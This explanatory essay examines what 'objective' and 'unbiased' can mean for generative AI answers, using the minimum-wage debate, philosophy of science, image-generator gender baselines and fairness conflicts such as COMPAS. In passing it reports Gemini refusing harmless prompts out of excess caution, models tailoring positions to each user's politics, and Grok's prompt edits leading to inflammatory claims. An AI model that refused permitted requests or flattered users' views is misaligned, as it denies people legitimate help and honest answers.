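# What Objectivity and Lack of Bias Mean for the Outputs of Generative AI

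## Why does a model give one answer and not another?

Hundreds of millions of people now get answers to political questions from generative AI systems, as Timoneda notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Users, companies and governments often ask that those answers be "objective" or "unbiased". Both words have several meanings, and an answer can fit one meaning but not another. These qualities are also harder to check in a chatbot than in a newspaper, because a chatbot writes a new answer for each person instead of showing everyone the same page, and its developer has shaped that answer in ways the person mostly cannot see.

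### The minimum wage as an example

One question will serve as an example throughout: "Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs, and should it be raised?" The US federal minimum has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*. News 12's *$25 an hour?* (2026) describes a bill that would raise it to $25 by 2032. A question is contested when informed people disagree on it because their values differ, the evidence is unsettled, or both, and both reasons apply here.

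Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but a difficult one. Economic theory allows either result. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* explains that employers who compete for workers will hire fewer when labour becomes more expensive, but where an employer has the power to hold wages down, a higher minimum wage can sometimes increase employment. The evidence is also open to dispute. Dube and Zipperer (2024) collected 88 studies in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, and the median estimate among those published in academic journals implies that job losses offset about 13 percent of the earnings low-wage workers would otherwise gain.

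Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, think the reassuring results on minimum wages and jobs are fragile. They reanalyzed the data from a prominent study of 138 American minimum-wage increases between 1979 and 2016, which had found no loss of jobs. That analysis had divided employment by each state's current population and counted only jobs paying between $4 below the new minimum and $5 above it. When Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez held the population figure constant, the same data showed a significant fall in employment, and they found further losses among jobs outside that wage range. The disagreement over the denominator is about why people leave a state, as City Journal explains in *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026). If they leave for unrelated reasons, a researcher should correct for their leaving; if they leave because the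 higher minimum reduced their job prospects, the correction hides part of the effect. On the other side, Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, estimated that California's increase raised fast-food pay by about 7 percent. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the estimated effect on jobs ranged from modestly negative to modestly positive.

Whether the minimum should rise is a separate question, because the answer depends on how much weight a person gives to the workers who gain and to those who lose. The Kent A. Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked separately whether an earlier proposal for a $9 minimum would make jobs noticeably harder to find and whether it would be desirable policy. The comments show that the two answers are only loosely related. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small loss of low-skilled jobs, yet thought low-skilled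 workers' earnings would rise on balance. Robert Hall of Stanford knew of fairly clean natural experiments that had found no effect on jobs, but doubted the policy, expecting somewhat more skilled workers to gain at the expense of the least skilled. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago wrote of the policy question: "Depends what your social welfare function looks like". Employment data cannot supply a social welfare function, which is an economist's rule for adding up different people's gains and losses.

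An answer also contains framing, the choices about presentation that are neither claims of fact nor judgments of value. Framing can tilt an answer even when every sentence is true and no opinion appears. For example, a writer can use the 13 percent figure to report that job losses cancel 13 percent of the gains, or that workers as a group keep 87 percent of them. Both describe the same result but leave different impressions. The writer must also decide whether to present Neumark or Dube first, whether to mention California, whether to use small restaurants or single parents as the illustration, and which claims to qualify.

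Framing also matters well outside politics. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from February 2025 and classed 44 percent as mainly subjective. In those, they looked for values in what a reply endorsed, what considerations it added and how it presented the user's options. For instance, someone who complains that their role at work doesn't suit them might be advised to reshape it, which favours personal agency, or to treat it as a chance to learn, which favours professional growth, though neither reply states a value outright. The Claude 3 and 3.5 models in the study have long since been replaced, but any adviser has to choose how to frame such a problem.

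### An answer is a sample

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images or other content by sampling from a learned probability distribution. To write text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, given everything written so far. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Suppose the answer so far is "Raising the minimum wage", and the model gives "may" a higher probability than "reduces". The software will draw the cautious "may" more often, but it will sometimes draw the blunter "reduces", and the rest of the answer has to fit whichever word it drew. Two people who ask the same model the same question can therefore get different answers.

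Bias can lie in a single answer or in the pattern across many. If a reply cites a made-up study or leaves out every finding of job losses, anyone can identify the fault from that reply alone. A single picture of a male chief executive isn't a fault in itself, but a viewer who saw a few hundred such pictures could notice that nearly all of them show men. Similarly, it is unremarkable for one answer to open with job losses, but a model that opens that way 95 times in 100 is slanted toward them.

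To find such leans, researchers must sample a model's answers repeatedly. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) gave several models 239 policy statements, each in six wordings under twelve sets of instructions. They drew thirty answers for each combination, or 2,160 per statement. On their scale, a score near 1 or −1 means that a model consistently supports or opposes a policy, and a score near 0 means that its answers vary between support and opposition. But a model that gives half its users a firm yes and the other half a firm no could score 0, even though each user gets a one-sided answer.

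The pattern may also depend on who is asking. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a 2025 experiment with ChatGPT, researchers gave the chatbot background about invented users without stating their politics. Replies to different users often covered the same topics but differed in reasoning and vocabulary. Randomness could explain many of the individual differences, but taken together, the replies to each user followed the views of Republican or Democratic voters.

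### Where human choices enter

The probabilities come from a series of decisions, beginning with data selection, in which developers choose the text the model learns from. In pre-training, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training sets of three openly documented model families and used other language models to label the documents. Most had no political slant. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data also correlated strongly with those of the models trained on it, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect). This makes it plausible that a model can acquire a political lean without anyone intending it, though a correlation over eight issues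 cannot prove that the data caused the lean.

Post-training, which follows a model's training on its main body of data, shapes how the model answers. Timoneda describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on examples of requests paired with good responses. Then they have it generate several answers to the same request, typically between four and nine, ask people to rank them, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that ranks highly. For the minimum-wage question, somebody has to decide whether a clear verdict is better than a survey of the literature. The people ranking the answers follow written guidance, which itself involves many judgment calls, and they also apply their own taste.

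A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer or business places before the user's message, often unseen by the user. It takes precedence over what the user writes, and a developer can change it in minutes without retraining the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces one week of edits to the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Three days later, it added a similar line. On 15 July, it added an instruction that responses must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two months earlier, Grok had begun making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification"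 of the prompt (The Decoder, 2025).

Retrieval adds outside documents, such as web search results, to the text the model uses to write its answer. If a search for minimum-wage research returns Neumark's papers and not Dube's, a model can summarise those papers faithfully and still mislead. Whoever sets the rules for sources therefore influences the answer, and the rules can change without notice. In February 2025 Grok briefly censored certain sources, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

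Some filters block certain requests before they reach the model, and others alter or withhold an answer before it reaches the user. A filter that blocked every question containing the word "should" would let through the factual half of the minimum-wage question and block the rest.

Many of these choices are steering, which means deliberately shifting a model's outputs toward a chosen aim through training, instructions or changes to its internal activity. Others are accidental results of what was on the web. Users usually cannot tell which is which, and outside researchers rarely can either, because developers disclose only part of the process. But researchers can see that different developers' models behave differently. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took positions and matched them to each user's politics, while Google's Gemma refused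 to take one. All six agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza. This shows that they were able to take sides, so any restraint on abortion came from how they were built.

### Is there an unshaped answer?

People disagree about whether shaping a model's answers distorts them. Some think a model trained on the world's writing would, by default, give the most truthful answers it could, and that developers make it worse by pushing it toward other aims. A US proposal of July 2026 on undisclosed steering roughly assumes this, at least as the law firm ZwillGen summarises it. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues instead that there is no natural, unshaped model to distort. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein, while Claude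 and Gemini added Henry Ford. None of these lists is wrong, and it is hard to see what the undistorted list would be.

The nearest thing to an unshaped model is a base model, which has been through pre-training and nothing else. It continues documents rather than really answering questions. Timoneda notes that it may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common in its training text. Because people of every sort wrote that text, a base model can write in many voices. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author who must keep track of each character's beliefs and motives. Given the opening of a story about an office rivalry, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one colleague sabotage the other with a lukewarm reference.

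Developers can prompt a base model to act as an assistant. One early method was to place fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training makes this character, the Assistant, the default and refines its traits, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) infers that if developers assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, its values come partly from those fragments, including some that nobody meant to include.

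A base model's likely answer to the minimum-wage question depends on whether the question appears below the masthead of a trade-union newsletter or that of a restaurant owners' association. Neither answer is the model's own view, if a base model can be said to have one, so it is hard to find an honest answer underneath the later training. Base models are not reliably even-handed either. In OLMo 3, the only family of models in which Ceron and colleagues could compare the stages of training, the base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained successors, though its answers were less consistent.

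Still, a model has to learn a good deal about the world to predict text well, and later training can distort its outputs by pulling them away from what it learned. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes an example from Marks and colleagues in which a chance event decided whether a harmless task would follow. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave the two outcomes even odds. The post-trained model was less accurate in this case because it gave noticeably higher odds to whichever outcome led to the harmless task.

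ZwillGen is right that developers have to work for accuracy, and a raw text predictor will repeat a popular error as readily as a fact. But the fact that every answer is shaped doesn't mean that every way of shaping it is equally good. A developer who trained a model to say that no study has ever linked minimum wages to job losses would make the model worse, and a reader could show this by citing Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez, without knowing what the model was like before. This test doesn't work for the question of whether the minimum wage should be raised, because there is no set of findings to check the answer against.

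## What can it mean to call an answer objective?

Someone who calls an answer objective is usually recommending that other people trust it. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), the philosopher Heather Douglas sums up what uses of the word have in common as "I endorse this and you should too", and then asks what grounds a speaker might have for the endorsement. One speaker means that the answer matches the facts, and another means that the writer kept personal values out of it. Philosophers of science have studied these meanings most closely, because scientists' authority depends on them, and much of what they found applies to a chatbot answering the minimum-wage question.

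### Matching the facts

In the most familiar sense, an objective claim describes the world correctly, regardless of who is observing it. Thomas Nagel called the ideal version of this the "view from nowhere", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains how he reached it. First, we realise that things in the world cause our perceptions by acting on our bodies. Next, we realise that the same things also have effects when nobody is perceiving them, so their true nature need not resemble how they seem. Finally, we try to describe that nature without relying on any particular viewpoint. Measurement partly achieves this. A day in Durham, in northern England, may feel hot to a local and cold to a visitor from Mexico, but both can accept that it was 21°C.

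By this standard, a minimum-wage increase in a given state either reduced employment or didn't, and an objective answer is one that gets this right. But we can only compare an answer with evidence, and evidence seldom settles a question by itself. Pierre Duhem, writing about physics in 1906, argued that every test of a theory also relies on background assumptions, so a surprising result may mean that the theory is false or only that one of the assumptions is. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez had the same employment data as the study they reanalyzed, and much of the disagreement depended on an assumption about why people leave a state.

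Douglas looks for signs of objectivity that people can check. Her classification leaves out knowledge that is independent of all human knowers, because nobody can check for it. People have more reason to trust a result when several independent methods produce it. Agreement between two minimum-wage studies would add little if both divided employment by the current population, because they could share the same error. People can also trust a result more when they can use it to do something else. Physicists believe in electrons partly because they use them to make images of other things. A budget office would have a similar reason to rely on an estimate if it had used that estimate to forecast the effects of several later minimum-wage increases well.

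### Keeping values out

The sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, thought that researchers are right to choose what to study according to their values, since social life is too complex to describe in full. But once a researcher has chosen a question about causes, the answer should hold for everyone, whatever they value. In his view, a social scientist can advise on how to reach a goal, but whether the goal is a good one is not a scientific question. Later philosophers developed a similar thought into the value-free ideal, which holds that scientists should keep moral, social and political values out of gathering evidence and judging hypotheses. Under this ideal, scientists may still prefer a theory because it is simple or predicts well, since many philosophers take those qualities as signs of truth.

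A chatbot that followed Weber would answer the factual half of the minimum-wage question and give conditional advice on the other half, without choosing between the user's possible goals. It would explain that Dube and Zipperer's median estimate is encouraging if the user mainly wants low-wage workers as a group to earn more, but a reason for caution if the user mainly wants to protect the least skilled from losing work.

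Douglas thinks people confuse three senses of objectivity. Detachment means not substituting wishes for evidence. Value freedom means keeping all values out of the reasoning. Value neutrality means allowing values but taking a balanced position among the reasonable ones, as a good literature review does. A chatbot that gives fair space to the workers who gain and to those who lose is neutral but not value-free, because someone had to judge which concerns deserved space. Douglas recommends neutrality for legitimate conflicts, such as between local industrial jobs and the health risks of pollution, but not when one of the competing positions is racist.

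She describes the neutral position as "reflectively centrist", which is risky for a developer to take literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Weber, notes that evidence doesn't support a view more strongly just because the view lies in the middle. A chatbot that recommended a minimum wage of $16 an hour, about halfway between today's $7.25 and the proposed $25, would have no more evidence for its position than either side has.

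Value judgments are also hard to avoid completely in ordinary language. Hilary Putnam noted that some words, such as "dangerous", describe and judge at once. "Living wage" is another such term. Writers can often find a more neutral substitute, but John Dupré argues that it leaves out the interest that led people to ask the question, which the original word expressed. Statistics can contain value judgments too. Julian Reiss points out that consumer-price indices are built on the assumption that whatever a person prefers is better for that person. Anyone who uses such an index to calculate how much buying power the minimum wage has lost since 2009 relies on that assumption.

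### How much evidence is enough?

The best-known argument against the value-free ideal concerns uncertainty, and it applies even to purely factual claims. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so Rudner concludes that scientists have to make ethical judgments to do science. Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

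Suppose a chatbot has to say flatly whether a certain minimum-wage increase would eliminate many jobs, and the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that it wouldn't. A false reassurance could lead to a policy that puts people out of work, while a false alarm could deny people a raise. Let *a* be the harm from a false reassurance, *b* the harm from a false alarm, and *p* the probability that few jobs would be lost. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *a* from reassuring the user and *p* × *b* from raising the alarm, so reassurance is the better choice only if *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs a probability above 50 percent, and would reassure the user. Someone who thinks a false reassurance is four times as bad needs more than 80 percent, and would raise the alarm. These two people would give opposite answers to the same factual question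 even though they agree about all the evidence.

In an earlier paper, *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argues that researchers face the same choice long before they announce a conclusion. Her main example is dioxin, a toxic pollutant that one study fed to rats, with 50 females at each dose. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in liver tumours, which could mean that the dose was safe or that 50 rats were too few to reveal an extra tumour in one rat out of a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set permitted levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the US. Wrongly assuming a threshold probably leaves people with too little protection, while wrongly assuming there is none probably makes the rules too strict. Similarly, an economist who can't tell why people left a state has to risk one error or the other when choosing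 a denominator.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This is an attractive rule for a chatbot, whose users care about different things. If it says there is about a 30 percent chance of large job losses, each user can decide whether that is high enough to act on. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value, and that this hypothesis could be mistaken too.

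Rudner's answer is weaker than it looks, because a small error in a probability usually does less harm than a wrong yes or no. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics that his argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. Gregor Betz thinks scientists can largely avoid such judgments if they express their uncertainty carefully, using words where the evidence doesn't support a number. Douglas's dioxin case answers Jeffrey better than Rudner does. By the time anyone calculates a probability, researchers have already classified doubtful samples and chosen a statistical model, and a reader of the final figure can't undo those choices. Similarly, a chatbot's estimate of 70 percent would depend on somebody's decision about which studies to count.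 The chatbot could at least mention the decisions that made the most difference.

Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a person requires, but never to serve as evidence, so the argument doesn't make facts a matter of taste. Wanting the minimum wage to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Where the evidence is overwhelming, values have little influence on the answer, because a mistake is too unlikely for its consequences to matter much.

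### Rules and criticism

A profession can also take the decision away from individuals by fixing the standard of evidence in advance. Isaac Levi argued that scientists commit themselves to common standards when they join a profession, such as a 5 percent level for statistical significance. This suggests another sense of objectivity, in which an answer is objective if it comes from a rule that would give the same result whoever applied it, like the score on a multiple-choice test. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call a related ideal "mechanical objectivity". Theodore Porter, who studied British actuaries and American army engineers, concluded that officials turn to numerical rules when they lack the standing to defend their own expertise. The Nixon administration adopted such a rule when it linked social security payments to a price index so that increases would no longer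 depend on political bargaining.

A developer might tell a chatbot to answer questions about the minimum wage by always reporting the median estimate from published studies. Anyone who applied this rule to Dube and Zipperer's collection would get the same 13 percent. But Douglas stresses that such a rule still reflects values even when it leaves no room for personal judgment. Somebody decided to exclude unpublished work and to report the middle estimate rather than the most worrying one.

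Following a fixed rule can also conflict with matching the facts. An increase to $25 would more than triple the federal minimum wage, and the studies may provide little evidence about a change that large. A chatbot following the rule would still report 13 percent, even though an accurate answer would need to include a warning that the figure might not apply.

Helen Longino treats objectivity as a property of communities. In her view, a method of inquiry is objective to the degree that criticism can change its results. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as peer review, and shared standards for judging it. Its members must revise their views in response, and qualified people must have equal intellectual authority. Douglas distinguishes this kind of objectivity from simple agreement. The Clark Center polled economists individually, which can show that they agree but not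 that their reasons would withstand criticism. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's challenge to the population figure is closer to the criticism Longino describes, because it gives other economists a specific claim to defend or abandon.

Someone still has to decide who takes part. If only economists do, they may share a blind spot, but a group with no common standards can hardly settle anything. A chatbot guided by Longino's account would report how far the argument had got, including unanswered objections, so its reply would be longer and less tidy than a median.

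Douglas distinguishes eight senses of objectivity and argues that none reduces to another. For example, a researcher can get the same result by several methods without anyone else agreeing with it. A group can agree because its members share a prejudice, and a person with no prejudice can misread an instrument. So when a company calls its chatbot objective, a user still has to ask in which sense.

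### Saying where an answer comes from

Donna Haraway and Sandra Harding, both feminist theorists of science, reject the view from nowhere. They argue that all human knowledge comes from some position in society, and that people in less privileged positions often notice things that others miss. A fast-food worker may know that after the last minimum wage increase the manager cut everyone's hours instead of dismissing anyone, which a count of jobs would not reveal. Harding therefore proposes "strong objectivity", which requires scientists to examine themselves, their communities and their practices as rigorously as they examine their subject. Critics such as Susan Haack doubt that this works equally well in every field. It is hard to see how class or gender could much influence a theory in physics, and there is no guarantee that research done from a particular standpoint will be more reliable.

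If a user asked whether the minimum wage should rise, a chatbot following Weber's approach would keep its developer's values out of the reply. Under Harding's approach, the chatbot would instead describe those values and the sort of people whose writing and ratings had shaped it.

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, in *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), proposed extending this approach to language models and giving up "bias" as the main term for discussing them. Bias, they argue, is deviation from a standard. When software makes decisions about people, a law or a statistical measure can supply that standard. They argue that there is none when a model writes an essay or gives advice, so calling the result biased leaves out what it is biased relative to. They cite a review of 189 papers on AI bias, 82 percent of which gave no working definition of the term. They suggest replacing it with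 "positionality", a social science term for the position a researcher speaks from and can be asked to answer for. People would then ask where an output is "spoken from" instead of whether it is biased.

They trace a model's position through the layers that produce it, from the training text to the conversation. At each layer, they identify the people responsible and compare what those people intended with what happened. For example, the builders of C4, a large collection of web text, wanted to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

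Murray-Rust and colleagues reject the idea, which they attribute to the companies that sell models, that a model's answers reflect no particular viewpoint. They also reject Neuman's more hopeful suggestion in *Justice After Identity* (2026) that a model potentially offers "a view from everywhere", since it represents many social identities without living as any of them. Neuman leaves open whether this amounts to impartial moral reasoning or merely averages the opinions in the training text. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a model does have a particular viewpoint, though its origins go unacknowledged, because particular people chose the text, rated the answers and wrote the instructions.

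One answer can be worse than another even if every answer reflects some standpoint. Every flat map of the world distorts it, but a map that puts Lyon in Spain is still wrong. A chatbot that misreported the research would also be wrong, however frankly it stated its position. Inconsistency is also a fault, whatever the chatbot's position. If a chatbot dismissed Neumark's work for lacking a randomised trial and then accepted Dube's without one, a reader could object without claiming a neutral viewpoint.

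Murray-Rust and colleagues rely on standards of this kind themselves. One of their main complaints, that people believe language models more than is warranted, makes sense only if there is some measure of how much belief an output deserves. Their proposal is therefore more convincing as an addition to talk of bias than as a replacement for it. It is most useful when two answers are both accurate and consistent but give different weight to the workers who gain and those who lose. Asking who chose the weights then explains more than calling one answer biased and gives the user something to dispute, although showing that one set of weights is better takes a moral argument.

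They also consider the objection that a model can't own a position as a person can, since it has no life experience and nobody can hold it to account. They reply that positionality is a diagnostic tool and doesn't require models to be real speakers. Even so, a person who states a position has to defend it or lose credibility, and for a chatbot only the developer or the business using it can take that responsibility.

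### The rules of newsrooms and Wikipedia

Journalists and encyclopedia editors need working rules whether or not philosophers agree. Under Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, editors must represent the significant views in reliable published sources fairly and in proportion to their prominence there. They must not present opinions as facts, or settled facts as opinions. In an article on the minimum wage, they can therefore report both Neumark's findings and Dube's, and say who supports an increase, but they can't recommend one. They give little or no space to a claim that hardly any reliable source supports. The policy works even if every editor has strong opinions, because it governs only the text. Its weakness is that it depends on sources. If published economists share a blind spot, a perfectly neutral article will reproduce it.

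News organisations commonly separate reporting from comment, verify claims before publishing them, and offer the people they criticise a chance to respond. British broadcasting rules require "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not give every view equal time. Reporters may also publish original research, which Wikipedia forbids its editors to do. For example, a reporter can obtain a restaurant chain's payroll records and write that its warnings about job losses were false. Jay Rosen and other critics of the press complain that reporters too often quote both sides without saying which is right. Rosen calls this "the view from nowhere", a phrase he borrowed from Nagel.

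A developer could train a chatbot to follow any of these rules, but the rules also depend on publishing a shared page that can be corrected, and a chatbot's answers have no such page. A Wikipedia reader who thinks Dube's work gets too little space can look up who wrote the passage and object on the article's public discussion page. If the objection succeeds, the next reader sees the corrected version.

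## What can it mean to call a model unbiased, and compared with what?

Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that people call models biased without saying relative to what. Statisticians always say. For them, the bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value:

bias = E[output] − true value

E[output] is the average the outputs would approach if someone repeated the procedure many times. The US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour. If a developer asks a chatbot for that figure thousands of times and the answers average $7.45, the chatbot's bias is about 20 cents.

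A chatbot can be unbiased in this sense and still be useless. If it answered $6.25 half the time and $8.25 the other half, its answers would average the correct $7.25, but each would be off by a dollar. A chatbot that always answered $7.30 would have a bias of five cents and be much more helpful. Danks and London point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (2017) that statisticians often accept some bias because it can make estimates from small samples less erratic.

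The definition also requires a true value, and many requests have none. For example, there is no correct gender for the person in "a photo of a surgeon". Danks and London therefore allow the standard to be moral or legal as well as statistical, so something can be biased by one standard but not another. In the US figures they cite, women were 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists, both far from women's share of the population. Whether either gap is a moral bias depends on how people came to enter or avoid those jobs, and on a view about how jobs ought to be distributed.

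### Choosing a baseline for a picture

A baseline is what someone compares an output with when they call it biased. In a hypothetical profession, 20 percent of the workers are women. Women appear in 15 percent of the pictures of that profession in a model's training data, and in 5 percent of the pictures the model generates. A developer then adjusts the model so that half of its pictures show women.

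| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Bias at 5% women | Bias after the correction to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profession today | 20% | −15 points | +30 points |
| The training pictures | 15% | −10 points | +35 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | −45 points | 0 |

The original model shows too few women by every baseline. The corrected model is unbiased if the baseline is equal shares of women and men. But if the baseline is the actual share of women in the profession, the corrected model shows too many women and is twice as biased as the original.

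The choice of comparison also matters in real measurements. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and compared them with US labour statistics. About 22 percent of American computer programmers are women, but women made up at most 3 percent of the generated ones. Averaged over all the occupations, the share of women in the pictures was 20 to 31 percentage points lower than in the workforce, depending on the version. Pilots were an exception, because 9 percent of American pilots are women and the three older versions showed between 12 and 20 percent. Those versions therefore showed too many female pilots compared with the workforce, but far too few compared with equal shares.

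Even "the real world" can supply more than one baseline. Gupta and Brown used a figure of 48 percent women for scientists, a category that includes both physicists (about 20 percent women) and psychologists (about 75 percent). For "cleaner", they had to average janitors (29 percent women) with housekeeping cleaners (89 percent). The workforce also differs between countries. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe it as an open question whether search results for "CEO" should show equal numbers of men and women or the proportions among chief executives where the user lives.

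Comparing a model with its training data still requires choosing which examples to count, even though the data is a fixed collection. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined whether early versions of Stable Diffusion copied the imbalances in their training pictures or exaggerated them. Women were 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10 percent of those in the generated ones. However, people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions stated the gender of 68 percent of the female mechanics and only 30 percent of the male ones. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, and among training pictures whose captions didn't either, women were 10 percent of the engineers, the same as in the output. Across 62 occupations, most of the apparent exaggeration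 came from which training pictures were counted, since the average fell from 12.6 points to 4.4 when the researchers used only training captions that resembled their prompts and named no gender.

An average over many jobs can also hide differences between them. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave 13 commercial image generators the same 75 prompts about people at work. Runway's Gen-4 showed men in 47 percent of its pictures overall, but in 96 percent of pictures of stereotypically male jobs and 4 percent of pictures of stereotypically female ones. Contreras measured how far men's share was from half, both in the pictures and in US labour data. By that measure, Gen-4 exaggerated the real imbalance by 44 percent, more than any other model. Amazon's Nova Canvas came closest to equal shares within each type of job but was furthest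 from the labour data, understating the real imbalance by 59 percent. Contreras's company sells the test, and the labour figures came from asking four language models to look them up, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that Nova Canvas ranked best on one baseline and worst on the other.

Which baseline to prefer depends partly on why the world looks as it does. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) separate two complaints about data. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, such as training pictures that show 15 percent women in a profession that is 20 percent women. Accurate data can still have societal bias if they record social structures that people have good reason to object to. If discrimination keeps women at 20 percent, a model that shows 20 percent is accurate but repeats the result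 of that discrimination. Danks and London accept that developers may sometimes deliberately choose training data that depart from present facts, as with a system that helps allocate healthcare, whose decisions will affect what the population looks like later.

The right proportion also depends on what the picture is for. A school that wants a careers poster has a reason to prefer equal shares of men and women, because the poster is meant to widen pupils' ideas of who can do the job. A journalist illustrating an article about how few women have entered the profession would want close to 20 percent women. Both might type the same prompt, and the model's default can't suit them both.

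### Changing only the name

A tester can also look for bias without a true value or a target share, by sending the same request twice and changing only the group it mentions. For example, the tester might put a man's name and then a woman's name on the same résumé. The model is unbiased in this sense if its answers don't differ by more than its ordinary random variation. This property is called invariance, and some tests of political slant check for it by swapping the names of parties or politicians.

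Invariance is a natural requirement for résumés, but a model can pass the test by giving everyone the same bad advice. Sometimes the answers should differ, as when a woman and a man ask which cancer screenings they need. Anthis and colleagues add that real people differ by much more than a changed word. Some researchers rewrite a prompt from Standard American English into African American English and compare the replies, but two people from different communities would also differ in ways other than writing style, some of which never appear in the text. Leaving the name out doesn't solve the problem either, because language models can often guess a writer's age, location and gender from what the person has posted online.

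### Google's Gemini pictures in 2024

A correction for one kind of bias can create others, as happened with Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. Google had just enabled the chatbot to generate pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently would not generate pictures of white people. The company suspended the feature about three weeks after launching it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", according to Michigan Public (2024).

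In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, or of a person walking a dog, may want to see such a range. Raghavan said the tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range. Over time, he said, the model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. He said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

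There is no true value for a picture of a person walking a dog, and showing a range of people is a reasonable aim. For a German soldier in 1943, the historical record provides something close to a true value, so the same adjustment produced clear errors. The refusals were a failure of invariance. Raghavan agreed that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Critics who called the pictures biased and engineers who had been trying to reduce bias could therefore both be describing the system correctly. Outsiders had little besides Google's account to go on, and Anthis and colleagues note that many complained about how little they knew about how Gemini made the pictures.

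### When fairness measures conflict

Bias can be hard to define even for tasks that have right answers. A model that sorts cases into two classes can make two kinds of mistake, and it may be impossible to treat two groups equally in every respect.

The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS isn't a generative model, but the same mathematics applies. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be true, and that when the groups reoffend at different rates, equally reliable ratings make something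 like the disparity ProPublica found unavoidable.

The same conflict would affect a chatbot that checks newspapers' claims and flags the ones it judges false. Four quantities describe its performance on each newspaper:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the newspaper's claims that really are false.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged claims that really are false.
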